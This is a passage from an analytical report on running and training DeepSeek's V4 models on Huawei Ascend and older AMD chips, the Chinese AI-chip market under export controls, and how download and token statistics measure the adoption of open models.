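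Huawei published its own benchmark figures, which give the time for one step of the model instead of the usual speed. It chose this measure because multi-token prediction makes speeds hard to compare. They depend on how many guesses the full model accepts, which varies with the text. Shan and colleagues praise Huawei's method, which is fairer than reporting a speed based on unusually predictable text. However, customers must measure how many tokens each step yields on their own text to work out their speed.

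### Serving V4-Flash on older hardware

A user's account of an older Huawei system is much less positive. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running V4-Flash on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 processors, each with 64 GB of memory. An 8-bit version of about 300 GB graded twenty other language models' answers to questions about safety and values. The paper also covers a second model, a derivative that joined V4-Flash to the image-processing part of a Qwen model. It kept its weights at 16 bits and took up about 540 GB.

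The second model, V4-Flash, used up memory quickly. Its weights took up 36 GB of the roughly 59 GB available on each chip, which left about 23 GB for the cache and other working data. The software could cut the model's matrices into at most eight slices, so Yu also had to divide the layers between two groups of eight chips.

The two jobs required twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in that lets vLLM use Huawei's chips. Several faults appeared only with images or when the layers were in two groups, so someone serving the standard text model would probably need fewer patches. V4 keeps several parallel streams of data between its layers, and the plug-in merged them at the boundary between the two groups. This fault was especially hard to notice because the engine kept producing text, but the text was wrong. After the repairs, the image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level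 questions with pictures, and matched or beat the results from its original software.

The service was unreliable even though its answers were correct. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported memory faults that crashed the program. Yu could not trace these to a particular operation and relied on a second program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total throughput was highest with about four streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests were waiting and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Each stream must have carried many requests at a time, so the peak at four streams does not mean that the machine could serve only four people.

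Yu presents the speeds as rough observations and had no Nvidia system to compare them with. They come from one machine and one series of the software, and later versions may have fixed some of the faults. The study is more useful as a record of what can go wrong than as a measure of speed. It is also compatible with SemiAnalysis's favourable view of the 950DT, because Huawei's engineers had prepared a standard model for their newest chip, while Yu ran an unusual model on an older one.

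A shortage of public code makes such repairs harder. *From Experience to Expertise* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote correct kernels for 92% of a set of basic tasks in CUDA but only 14% in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language. Models have been trained on far more CUDA code than Ascend C code, and most programmers have also seen far more CUDA.

Software can narrow this gap. Fan and colleagues, several of whom work for Huawei, built an AI agent that records which earlier fixes proved useful. They gave it up to 30 attempts at each of 88 operations on the Ascend 910C. It produced a correct kernel for 95.5% of them, compared with 84.1% for the best alternative they tested. Most of its working kernels were also faster than the versions in Huawei's PyTorch software. The test used separate operations rather than a whole model, so it didn't cover faults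 like the ones Yu found between groups of chips. The results do suggest that a lack of Ascend programmers will matter less than it did.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes a port to the MI250, an older AMD chip without circuits for multiplying 4-bit numbers. The machine had four MI250s, each with two processors and about 64 GB of memory per processor. Huang left DeepSeek's weights in their original format and wrote kernels for SGLang that unpack them to 8-bit integers as the model generates text. Unpacking the weights in advance was slower because the chip then had to read twice as much data.

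An early version, on four of the eight processors, seemed to produce about 60 tokens per second, but its output was wrong. One kernel returned only zeros, and after Huang replaced it, a later step turned out to put blocks of results in the wrong order. The first corrected version produced about 15 tokens per second. New kernels and faster communication between the processors raised the speed back to 60, with valid output, and to about 74 by August.

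By September the model ran on all eight processors. It generated 88.63 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 1,327.10 for 64 requests at once, or about 21 for each. These figures are medians of three rounds with prompts of about 512 tokens of public program code, and they cover only the period when every request was generating text. Including the waiting at the start and end lowers the total for 64 requests to about 830 tokens per second.

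The evidence for speed is stronger than the evidence for quality. Huang checked individual kernels against reference calculations and quickly tested the whole model with a question about the capital of France, but did not run a broad accuracy benchmark. The system also reserved space for a million tokens of context but never filled it. Even so, an academic author got a current model to run at a useful speed on a chip older than the model's number format, though not until almost five months after V4's release.

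### Training on Chinese chips

Everything so far concerns inference, and a chip that can run a model may still be a poor choice for training one. Training needs more memory. The system computes an output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and it must store many intermediate results until it finishes. AdamW, a widely used training method, also keeps an extra copy of each weight and two running averages for it. If all three use 32 bits, they take 12 bytes per weight, or 19.2 TB for V4-Pro, which is 24 times the size of its weights at 4 bits. Faults also set training back further. Yu's inference service could restart and carry on, but a training run across many chips has to return to its last saved state.

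In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Huawei's chips, but that technical problems had forced it back to Nvidia hardware. This account comes second-hand from Jackson (2025), *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, which doesn't identify the problems, so it is unclear whether the chips, the network or the software was at fault.

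Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe the following month. They had trained R1 further on Ascend chips, without DeepSeek's involvement, to avoid politically sensitive and other prohibited content. Huawei changed how a finished model behaved, while DeepSeek was trying to produce a new one. Jackson's comment that Huawei appeared to have succeeded where DeepSeek had failed is therefore misleading.

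*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a stronger result. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's training team trained both V4 models further on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system, which uses Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all of the weights, including V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. It first continued training on text about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and then fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 worked examples.

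With the existing open-source setup, only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical computing power went into the model's calculations, and communication took up 52.2% of the recorded working time. The backward step of V4's attention took more time than any other single operation outside communication, mostly leaving the units that multiply numbers idle while the chip moved data. The team changed how it split the model, moved AdamW's extra data to the host computers' memory and rewrote the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent. These changes raised the share of computing power used for the model's calculations to 34.22%, nearly three times the starting figure. The comparison is with an untuned setup on the same kind of chip, so it doesn't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia.

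Training also improved the models' average scores on four operations research tests. V4-Pro's rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, and V4-Flash's rose by 11.27 percentage points to 71.81%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. These gains are evidence that the chips computed the weight changes correctly, because training would be unlikely to improve the scores if they hadn't.

The 2026 result is good evidence that the Ascend 910C can carry out every part of training on a model of V4-Pro's size, which was in doubt a year earlier. It does not contradict the report about R2, because training a new model takes far longer. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to train V4-Pro from scratch, and faults like the ones Yu recorded have many more chances to interrupt a run of that length.

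## What market data show about chip demand, supply and prices

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1, Nvidia's market value fell by more than $600 billion. Many investors concluded that if a cheap model could match expensive ones, AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia's sales have since grown substantially. In China, many buyers moved from Nvidia to Huawei, but US and Chinese government restrictions explain more of that shift than open models do.

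### Nvidia's share price and its sales

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can drop sharply even if no customer cancels an order. The timing also suggests that investors reacted to publicity, since V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, 2025) found that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered within a few months. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that shares in SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI processors, rose 10% in Hong Kong on the day DeepSeek released V4. That rise is equally weak evidence of how many chips customers would buy.

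The investors' reasoning also had a gap. A new model that needs a tenth of the computing for each answer reduces demand for chips only if people ask for less than ten times as many answers and developers don't put the savings into larger models. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as arguing that developers put all such savings into training smarter models.

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre total. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before. Some of these customers run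 open-weight models, but the sales figures don't list their purchases separately. The sales don't show that open models enlarged the market for AI chips, though cheap models clearly did not shrink it.

Nvidia's growth also provides little evidence about China. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company's forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing there.

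### Orders for Huawei's Ascend 950

A few days after V4 came out in April 2026, three unnamed people told Reuters about a rush for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had approached Huawei about new orders, and companies that rent out computing power were also trying to buy the chips, according to The Standard's version of the story, *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the price of the 950PR, the variant then entering mass production, rose by about 20%.

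V4 probably added to demand that already existed. Huawei had distributed samples in January, and by March ByteDance and Alibaba were planning orders.

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, with full-scale shipments in the second half. V4 could hardly have raised that number within the year. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, according to a Tom's Hardware article copied on SoylentNews. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, takes about three months with similar technology. A wafer SMIC started on the day of V4's release would therefore become usable processors in late December. Until then, extra demand could raise prices and change who got the chips.

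DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would stay limited until 950PR supernodes shipped "at scale", according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced that the 950 supernode had entered large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei said at the same event that more than 1,000 older 910C supernodes were in use, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives no such number for the 950. Huawei also scheduled a cloud service on 950 clusters to launch on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*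 (2026).

Supply still fell well short of demand. The 910C had sold out by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). In September, Reuters reported that Huawei could not fully meet demand at home and was limiting supplies abroad, according to the Ukrainian site Компьютерное Обозрение (2026, *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь*). By December, some companies that had switched to Ascend in the previous two months faced a wait until the second half of 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (2026, *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*). It also reported that Huawei was still testing supernodes that use the 950DT variant and are intended mainly for training.

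Huawei's 950-series systems reached customers, including DeepSeek, in the second half of the year. No independent count is available, so it is unclear whether Huawei met its target of 750,000.

### Who sells AI chips in China

Estimates of Chinese chip makers' share of their home market in 2026 range from about half to nearly 90%. The research firm IDC counts the chips each company ships. Dir.bg's *Nvidia губи Китай* reports IDC's figures for 2025, and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026. Bernstein's estimate for 2025, reported in ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*, measures the value of sales. TrendForce's forecast covers only high-end chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*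 (2026).

| Estimate | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025, by units | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| Bernstein, 2025, by value | About 40% | About 40% | Over half |
| IDC, first half of 2026, by units | 34% | 28% | At least 47% |
| Bernstein forecast for 2026, without H200 sales | 8% | 55–60% | Most of the market |
| Bernstein forecast for 2026, with H200 sales | 30–35% | 45–48% | Most of the market |
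| TrendForce forecast for 2026, high-end chips | Part of the remaining 10% | Not given | Nearly 90% |

The 47% is the sum of the five Chinese companies whose shares Reuters reported, so the full figure is probably higher.

TrendForce and IDC must be counting different chips. IDC expects shipments to grow by 19% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 4.8 million. Nvidia's 678,000 chips from the first half would be 14% of that even if it shipped no more that year, while TrendForce leaves only about 10% for all foreign suppliers. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. In May, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the company's share at zero, which makes sense only for official sales.

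IDC's half-year count is the best guide to what buyers received because it covers completed shipments, but it counts every chip equally, regardless of speed. In DeepSeek's published results, one Huawei 950DT ran inference at about 30–40% of the speed of an Nvidia B200, so Huawei's share of China's computing power may be much smaller than its share of chips.

### Why Huawei gained

Most of the recent increase in Huawei's chip shipments came before V4. IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, about 500,000 in the second and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The increase before V4 followed two government decisions. In April 2025 the United States barred sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been allowed to export, though it later partly reversed the ban. That September, China's internet regulator told companies to stop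 buying another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules, according to Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc*. Both decisions may have contributed to Huawei's growth, as may R1, which was already public by then.

Bernstein expected Nvidia to have 30–35% of the market if it could sell the H200 in China, and 8% if it couldn't. The available models were the same in both cases, so the difference is a rough estimate of the effect of allowing H200 sales on Nvidia's share.

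The US and Chinese governments had both approved H200 exports to China by April 2026, but their conditions conflicted. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for operations abroad. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in large numbers, according to a Reuters report cited in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). That is almost as many chips as Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year.

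Nvidia's production also limited supply. Chinese companies had ordered about 6 million of its RTX Pro 5500 chips, worth about $70 billion, but expected to receive only tens of thousands within four months, according to a Bloomberg report in The Standard, *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026). Buyers may have ordered more than they needed, as companies often do in a shortage. Even so, the orders amount to three times all the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so Chinese companies clearly still wanted Nvidia's chips seven months after V4 came out on Huawei's.

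The contribution of open models is harder to isolate. Because DeepSeek published V4's weights, Alibaba and Tencent could sell access to the model on the day of its release, and they needed chips to do so. If V4 had been closed, more of its users would have gone to DeepSeek, which would have needed the chips instead. Openness may therefore have changed who bought Ascend processors more than how many the market needed. DeepSeek gave buyers a reason to choose Ascend by adapting V4 to Huawei's hardware, but it could have adapted a closed model too.

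State-owned companies may be among the largest customers. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026) ranks China Mobile first among buyers of the Ascend 950, with 47 billion yuan of purchases, and DeepSeek fourth. The article does not give a source for its data, so it is only weak evidence that government policy drove demand.

### Open models and chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions hurt partly because most AI software works best on Nvidia's hardware, so switching suppliers takes months of engineering. An open model that runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips reduces that work for every company that wants to use the model. As more customers buy Ascend chips, programmers have more reason to write software for them, and the revenue helps Huawei fund its next chip.

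Huang made a version of this argument shortly before V4's release. He called a DeepSeek model that came out on Huawei first "a horrible outcome" for the United States. He wanted permission to sell more chips to China, so he had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes how Huawei and DeepSeek each supply what the other lacks. DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips on. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its programming tools, which other developers can reuse. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek's reported plans are consistent with this forecast. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* cites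 a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also plans to train its next model on Ascend.

The opposing argument is that Huawei can already sell nearly every advanced chip it makes, so better software cannot increase its sales much. American restrictions keep SMIC from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Shan and Patel add that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts the rest into weaker versions.

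Manufacturing looks like the tighter limit for 2026 and 2027, given how long customers have to wait. Software still matters because it determines how much work each chip can do. If Ascend chips gained as much from new software as Nvidia's B200 did on V4-Pro, the effect on inference would equal that of making nearly 70% more chips. Reliable demand also makes new factories less risky to build. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. CSIS argued in early 2025 that export controls could at best slow Huawei and SMIC.

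Chinese developers can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). In November the US Commerce Department moved to block this access. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres abroad that serve such companies must also identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

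Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to hurt China's AI industry at first but to speed up work on domestic alternatives. The December report of year-long waits for Ascend chips attributes the surge in demand to the new American controls. The controls may have brought Huawei more customers that autumn than any model release did.

### What hosts charge for the same model

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and V4-Flash at $0.28. Gordon compares these with $30 for OpenAI's model, $25 for Anthropic's and $4 for Moonshot's Kimi. These price differences don't show the effect of competition between hosts, because DeepSeek set its prices before any other company could sell V4, and the models differ in size and ability.

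Competition between hosts that sell the same weights should push the price towards the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that cost at about $0.16 for V4-Pro on Nvidia's best system. If a host with similar costs charged $3, a second could take its customers by charging $2.50, and the price would keep falling until it barely covered chips, electricity, staff and a normal profit. Real costs are higher than the estimate whenever chips stand idle, and Chinese hosts cannot legally import the Nvidia system.

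Alibaba Cloud matched DeepSeek's official prices on the day of release instead of undercutting them. The chip shortage is a likely explanation, because a host whose processors are already busy gains nothing by attracting more customers with a lower price. DeepSeek itself offered a 75% discount until 5 May, which would have brought V4-Pro down to $0.87. It also said the regular price could fall significantly once Huawei's 950 supernodes shipped at scale. This is consistent with the idea that computing costs determine what users pay, but one host's launch price does not show how far competition later lowered prices.

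Later price comparisons need care because a host can charge less by storing the weights with fewer bits or by answering more slowly. Licences can also affect prices. Moonshot's separate agreements with large hosts of Kimi K3 allow it to ask for a share of their revenue, which would keep prices above the cost of computing. DeepSeek gave up that option for V4 by choosing the MIT licence.

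## Downloads, derivatives and tokens recorded by platforms

Records from the platforms that distribute and serve models are better evidence than chip sales of which models people run. Hugging Face counts downloads and records which model each derivative started from. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, counts tokens. By early 2026, Chinese open models led American ones on all three measures. However, estimates of their share of downloads range from 17% to 56%, mostly because of differences in what was counted.

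### Downloads of every kind of model

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face publishes only the last 30 days of downloads for each model, but four of the nine authors worked there, and the team used the company's internal records.

Much of the traffic in those records comes from software. The team counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads.

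Some programs also keep downloading old models that hardly anyone still uses. For example, vLLM's automatic tests download a small model called OPT-125M. In their main analyses, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, a rule they call a rolling window. The rule also excludes some real use, such as when a hospital installs a two-year-old model because its staff already know it.

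The team also had to decide who gets credit when someone downloads a modified copy of a model. If a volunteer quantizes a Qwen model and uploads the result, its downloads could count for the volunteer or for Alibaba. Both choices are reasonable, and the study uses each in different places. Longpre and colleagues call crediting the original developer "recursive attribution", because it follows the chain of derivatives back to the original model.

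Hugging Face's records often omit facts such as how a developer trained a model. To fill these in, the researchers paid annotators to read the documentation of the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all. The findings about training methods and data therefore cover only these popular models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads.

### Concentration and intermediaries

The researchers used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study competition, to measure how far a few developers dominate the hub. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so the largest shares count most. If one developer has half the downloads and five others have a tenth each, the index is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30. Ten equal developers would give 0.10, and a monopoly would give 1. They also report the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all participants, including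 the many developers whose models hardly anyone downloads.

In 2021 the index stood at about 0.6 for countries and 0.3 for developers. The paper gives these values in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because the index can't exceed the largest single share. The United States had more than 60% of downloads, while Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60%. Downloads became less concentrated after Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, appeared in 2022 and thousands of people published their own variants.

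The study's list of the ten largest uploaders, for models created in the year to August 2025, implies a concentration index of about 0.05, the same as for twenty developers of equal size. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. A later manuscript of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, under review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, describes its subject as "download-based concentration". This is more exact than the first version's references to economic power, since most downloads are free and may earn the developer nothing.

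The largest uploader in that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which converts other people's models for LM Studio, an app that runs them on a personal computer. The comfy account repackages image and video models for a popular graphics program, and mlx-community converts models for Apple's chips. Together these three intermediaries received over 22% of downloads.

Intermediaries convert published models into versions that can run on the machines most people own. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, because a small number of users with powerful hardware pulled up the average. Everyone else needs small models or compressed versions of large ones. Quantized models, which store weights in fewer bits, grew from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.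 Intermediaries decide which models to convert and how many bits to keep, so they influence which models people can run at home and how well those models work.

### Disclosure of training data

Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data were disclosed and publicly available, but in 2025 the figure was 39%. The share going to models that disclosed nothing about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%, overtaking the share for models with publicly available data for the first time. The remaining downloads went to models that described their data only in part or used data that outsiders could not obtain.

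Part of the fall comes from a labelling rule. For a derivative, the annotators considered only the data its maker had added. A quantized copy of a fully documented model adds no data, so under the instructions it would count as undisclosed. Quantized models were 12.2% of downloads in 2025 and practically absent before 2023. If all of them came from documented models, correcting the labels would raise the 2025 figure to about 52%. Files repackaged without quantization could add a little more, but the fall would still be large.

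Longpre and colleagues separate open-source models from open-weight ones by whether their developers disclose the training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the complete training code, so models that meet the full definition probably received less than 39% of downloads.

### Language models alone

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT, chosen because other developers build on them. It excluded image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, the Chinese total was 97 million and the American total was 177 million.

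Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Its models were downloaded 942 million times, about twice as often as Meta's Llama models. The growth came mainly from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights or fewer had as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies combined. DeepSeek leads only among models with more than 250 billion weights, where it has 47% of downloads.

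The date on which Chinese models took the lead is uncertain because the counting method changed at about the same time. For the period up to 10 July 2025, Lambert and Brand used data from Hugging Face and removed days with abnormally high counts. From August onwards they used their own daily records without that filter. Chinese models moved ahead in late July, with a lead of 23 million downloads. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes outliers of more than 10 million downloads for a single Qwen model, so two or three of them could have produced the whole lead. Such outliers are much less likely to explain the gap of 428 million the following March, which would take more than forty of them.

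Derivatives are a useful check on downloads because making one takes some work. Lambert and Brand counted derivatives that name a tracked model as their base and have more than five downloads, excluding conversions for personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. Spam still got through the filter, and Lambert and Brand attribute most of a spike in June 2024 to it. The count also misses derivatives that companies keep private.

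### Why estimates of China's share differ

For models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues give China 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. China has 56% of cumulative downloads in the ATOM data. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the previous year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States, citing the same project that produced the 17.1% figure.

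| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All types of model, created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The same figures without individuals and international groups | Organizations with a known country | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads over the year before spring 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| The Decoder | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
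| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

The largest difference comes from uploads with no country label. Longpre and colleagues recorded the headquarters of organizations but not the nationality of individuals, partly to protect their privacy. In their leaderboard, individuals received 33.8% of downloads and international or online groups another 23.8%. Excluding these two groups raises their figure for China to 40% (second row). Lambert and Brand assign every model they track to one of three regions.

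The studies also count modified copies differently. If someone downloads a Qwen model converted by lmstudio-community, Longpre and colleagues' leaderboard counts the download for an international group. Under recursive attribution, it would count for China. Lambert and Brand would probably not count it, because they track the developers' own releases and exclude such conversions from their derivatives.

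The choice of models also affects the results. The wider study includes image generators and older kinds of text model, where American and European developers and volunteers are strong, while the ATOM list covers the type of model in which Chinese companies have invested most. The shares reported by The Decoder correspond to about 6 billion downloads, nearly three times the total that Longpre and colleagues analysed. These shares probably come from the project's public dashboard, which uses counts without removing repeated downloads.

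Despite these differences, both studies found China narrowly ahead of the United States in the summer of 2025. Their agreement adds some support to the finding because they filtered the data differently, but they are not fully independent, since both depend on Hugging Face's logs.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Lambert and Brand include figures from OpenRouter because token counts show that people used a model, whereas downloads show only that someone fetched it. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 alone reached 75.6% in June 2025. By January DeepSeek had 31.1%, and Xiaomi had gone from nothing to 27.2% with a model it had released the month before.

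Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it. They object that the platform offers a limited selection of models to a limited group of users, and that its figures overrepresent models that users cannot easily query elsewhere. The data omit, for example, Llama use on a company's own servers and Qwen use bought directly from Alibaba Cloud.

This objection is convincing if the aim is to estimate market shares. OpenRouter's users can also switch models by changing a line in their settings, so a temporary discount might move the figures as much as lasting demand does. The data that Lambert and Brand received also cover only the ten most used open models each month. Meta's share in these data fell from 37.4% to zero by August 2025, but the zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten.

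OpenRouter is still useful as a check on downloads. Both sources show that Chinese models gained on American ones, but Qwen dominates downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in tokens. Lambert and Brand's explanation is that Qwen offers many small models that people download and adapt, while DeepSeek offers a few large ones that most people can use only through a host. If they are right, a ranking by downloads will underrate DeepSeek however carefully it is filtered.

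### The Relative Adoption Metric

Small models attract far more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run and programmers use them in automated tests. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to compare a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the number of times people have downloaded model *m* in the *t* days since its release, and *C*₁₀ is the cutoff for its size class *b*. Lambert and Brand take about twenty of the most downloaded models in the class and set the cutoff at the tenth-highest download count *t* days after release. They use the tenth-highest count instead of an average because a single very popular model can distort an average. They also never let the cutoff fall from one date to the next.

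Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The cutoff for models with 1 to 5 billion weights was about 24,000, so its RAM score was 166,000 / 24,000, or roughly 7. After 60 days its downloads had grown 38-fold to 6.3 million, but its score had fallen to 4.1 because the cutoff had grown faster, to about 1.5 million.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had almost the same number of downloads at the same age, 6.5 million. It scored 13.7 because about 475,000 downloads were enough for tenth place among models with 100 to 250 billion weights. The metric shows its success among models of similar size, which a ranking by downloads alone would hide among dozens of small models.

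However, a model can score below 1 and still have done better than most of its competitors, because the cutoff comes from the most popular models in each class. The hub has also grown quickly, so a model from 2023 had fewer potential users in its first month than one from 2026, which makes older records easier to beat.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 1 at every date that Lambert and Brand measured. It had 25,000 downloads after a week (a score of 0.41) and 648,000 after 90 days (0.59). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model in the same class, had 10.4 million after 90 days. DeepSeek-V3.2's low uptake seems odd given that Huawei and Cambricon had supported the experimental version, V3.2-Exp, on the day it came out.

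The two facts are compatible. V3.2-Exp is a separate release, so its downloads don't count towards V3.2's. Many users of Huawei and Cambricon chips are in China, where they can get the files from ModelScope or query the model through a cloud service. Support from a chip maker makes a model easier to run, but it doesn't give users a reason to download it from Hugging Face in particular.

The low score may also have been temporary. An appendix to Lambert and Brand's report gives V3.2 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026, the fourth-highest total in its class. The model had not yet reached its 180-day mark, so it must have gained more than 15 million downloads in less than three months. If both figures are correct, V3.2 went from well below the 180-day cutoff of about 1.1 million to nearly fifteen times that number. Real demand might have surged, a program might have started downloading the files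 repeatedly, or the two tables might count different sets of files. The report does not show which, so its statement that V3.2 "underperformed" is unreliable.

### What download counts miss

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and several kinds of use involve few requests or none.

- **Private copies.** A single download can supply a whole company for years.
- **Cloud services.** One copy can serve all of a host's customers, which matters most for the largest models.
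- **ModelScope and other hubs.** Chinese users have a large hub at home, so Hugging Face probably undercounts Chinese models in their own market.
- **Automated pulls.** Lambert and Brand think that repeated downloads by software inflate the counts of small models most.
- **Deleted models.** Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data.

These errors do not cancel out, because private copies and cloud services hide the use of large models while automated pulls exaggerate the use of small ones. Download counts therefore favour a company like Alibaba, with its many small models, over one like DeepSeek. The net effect on comparisons between countries is less clear. Leaving out ModelScope lowers China's count, but automated downloads of small Qwen models raise it.

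*Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of a report by Hugging Face, says that coding agents now call the hub directly, which adds a newer kind of automated traffic. Anthropic's Claude Code made 67.8% of these agent requests in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. With swings this large, a change in one popular program could alter a model's monthly downloads even if people's opinion of the model stayed the same.

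### Counts from the second half of 2026

That report, which Hugging Face published on 14 August 2026, has the newest detailed figures. The hub had 2.96 million public model repositories, the folders in which developers publish their files. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of them received 99.2% of all downloads. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022.

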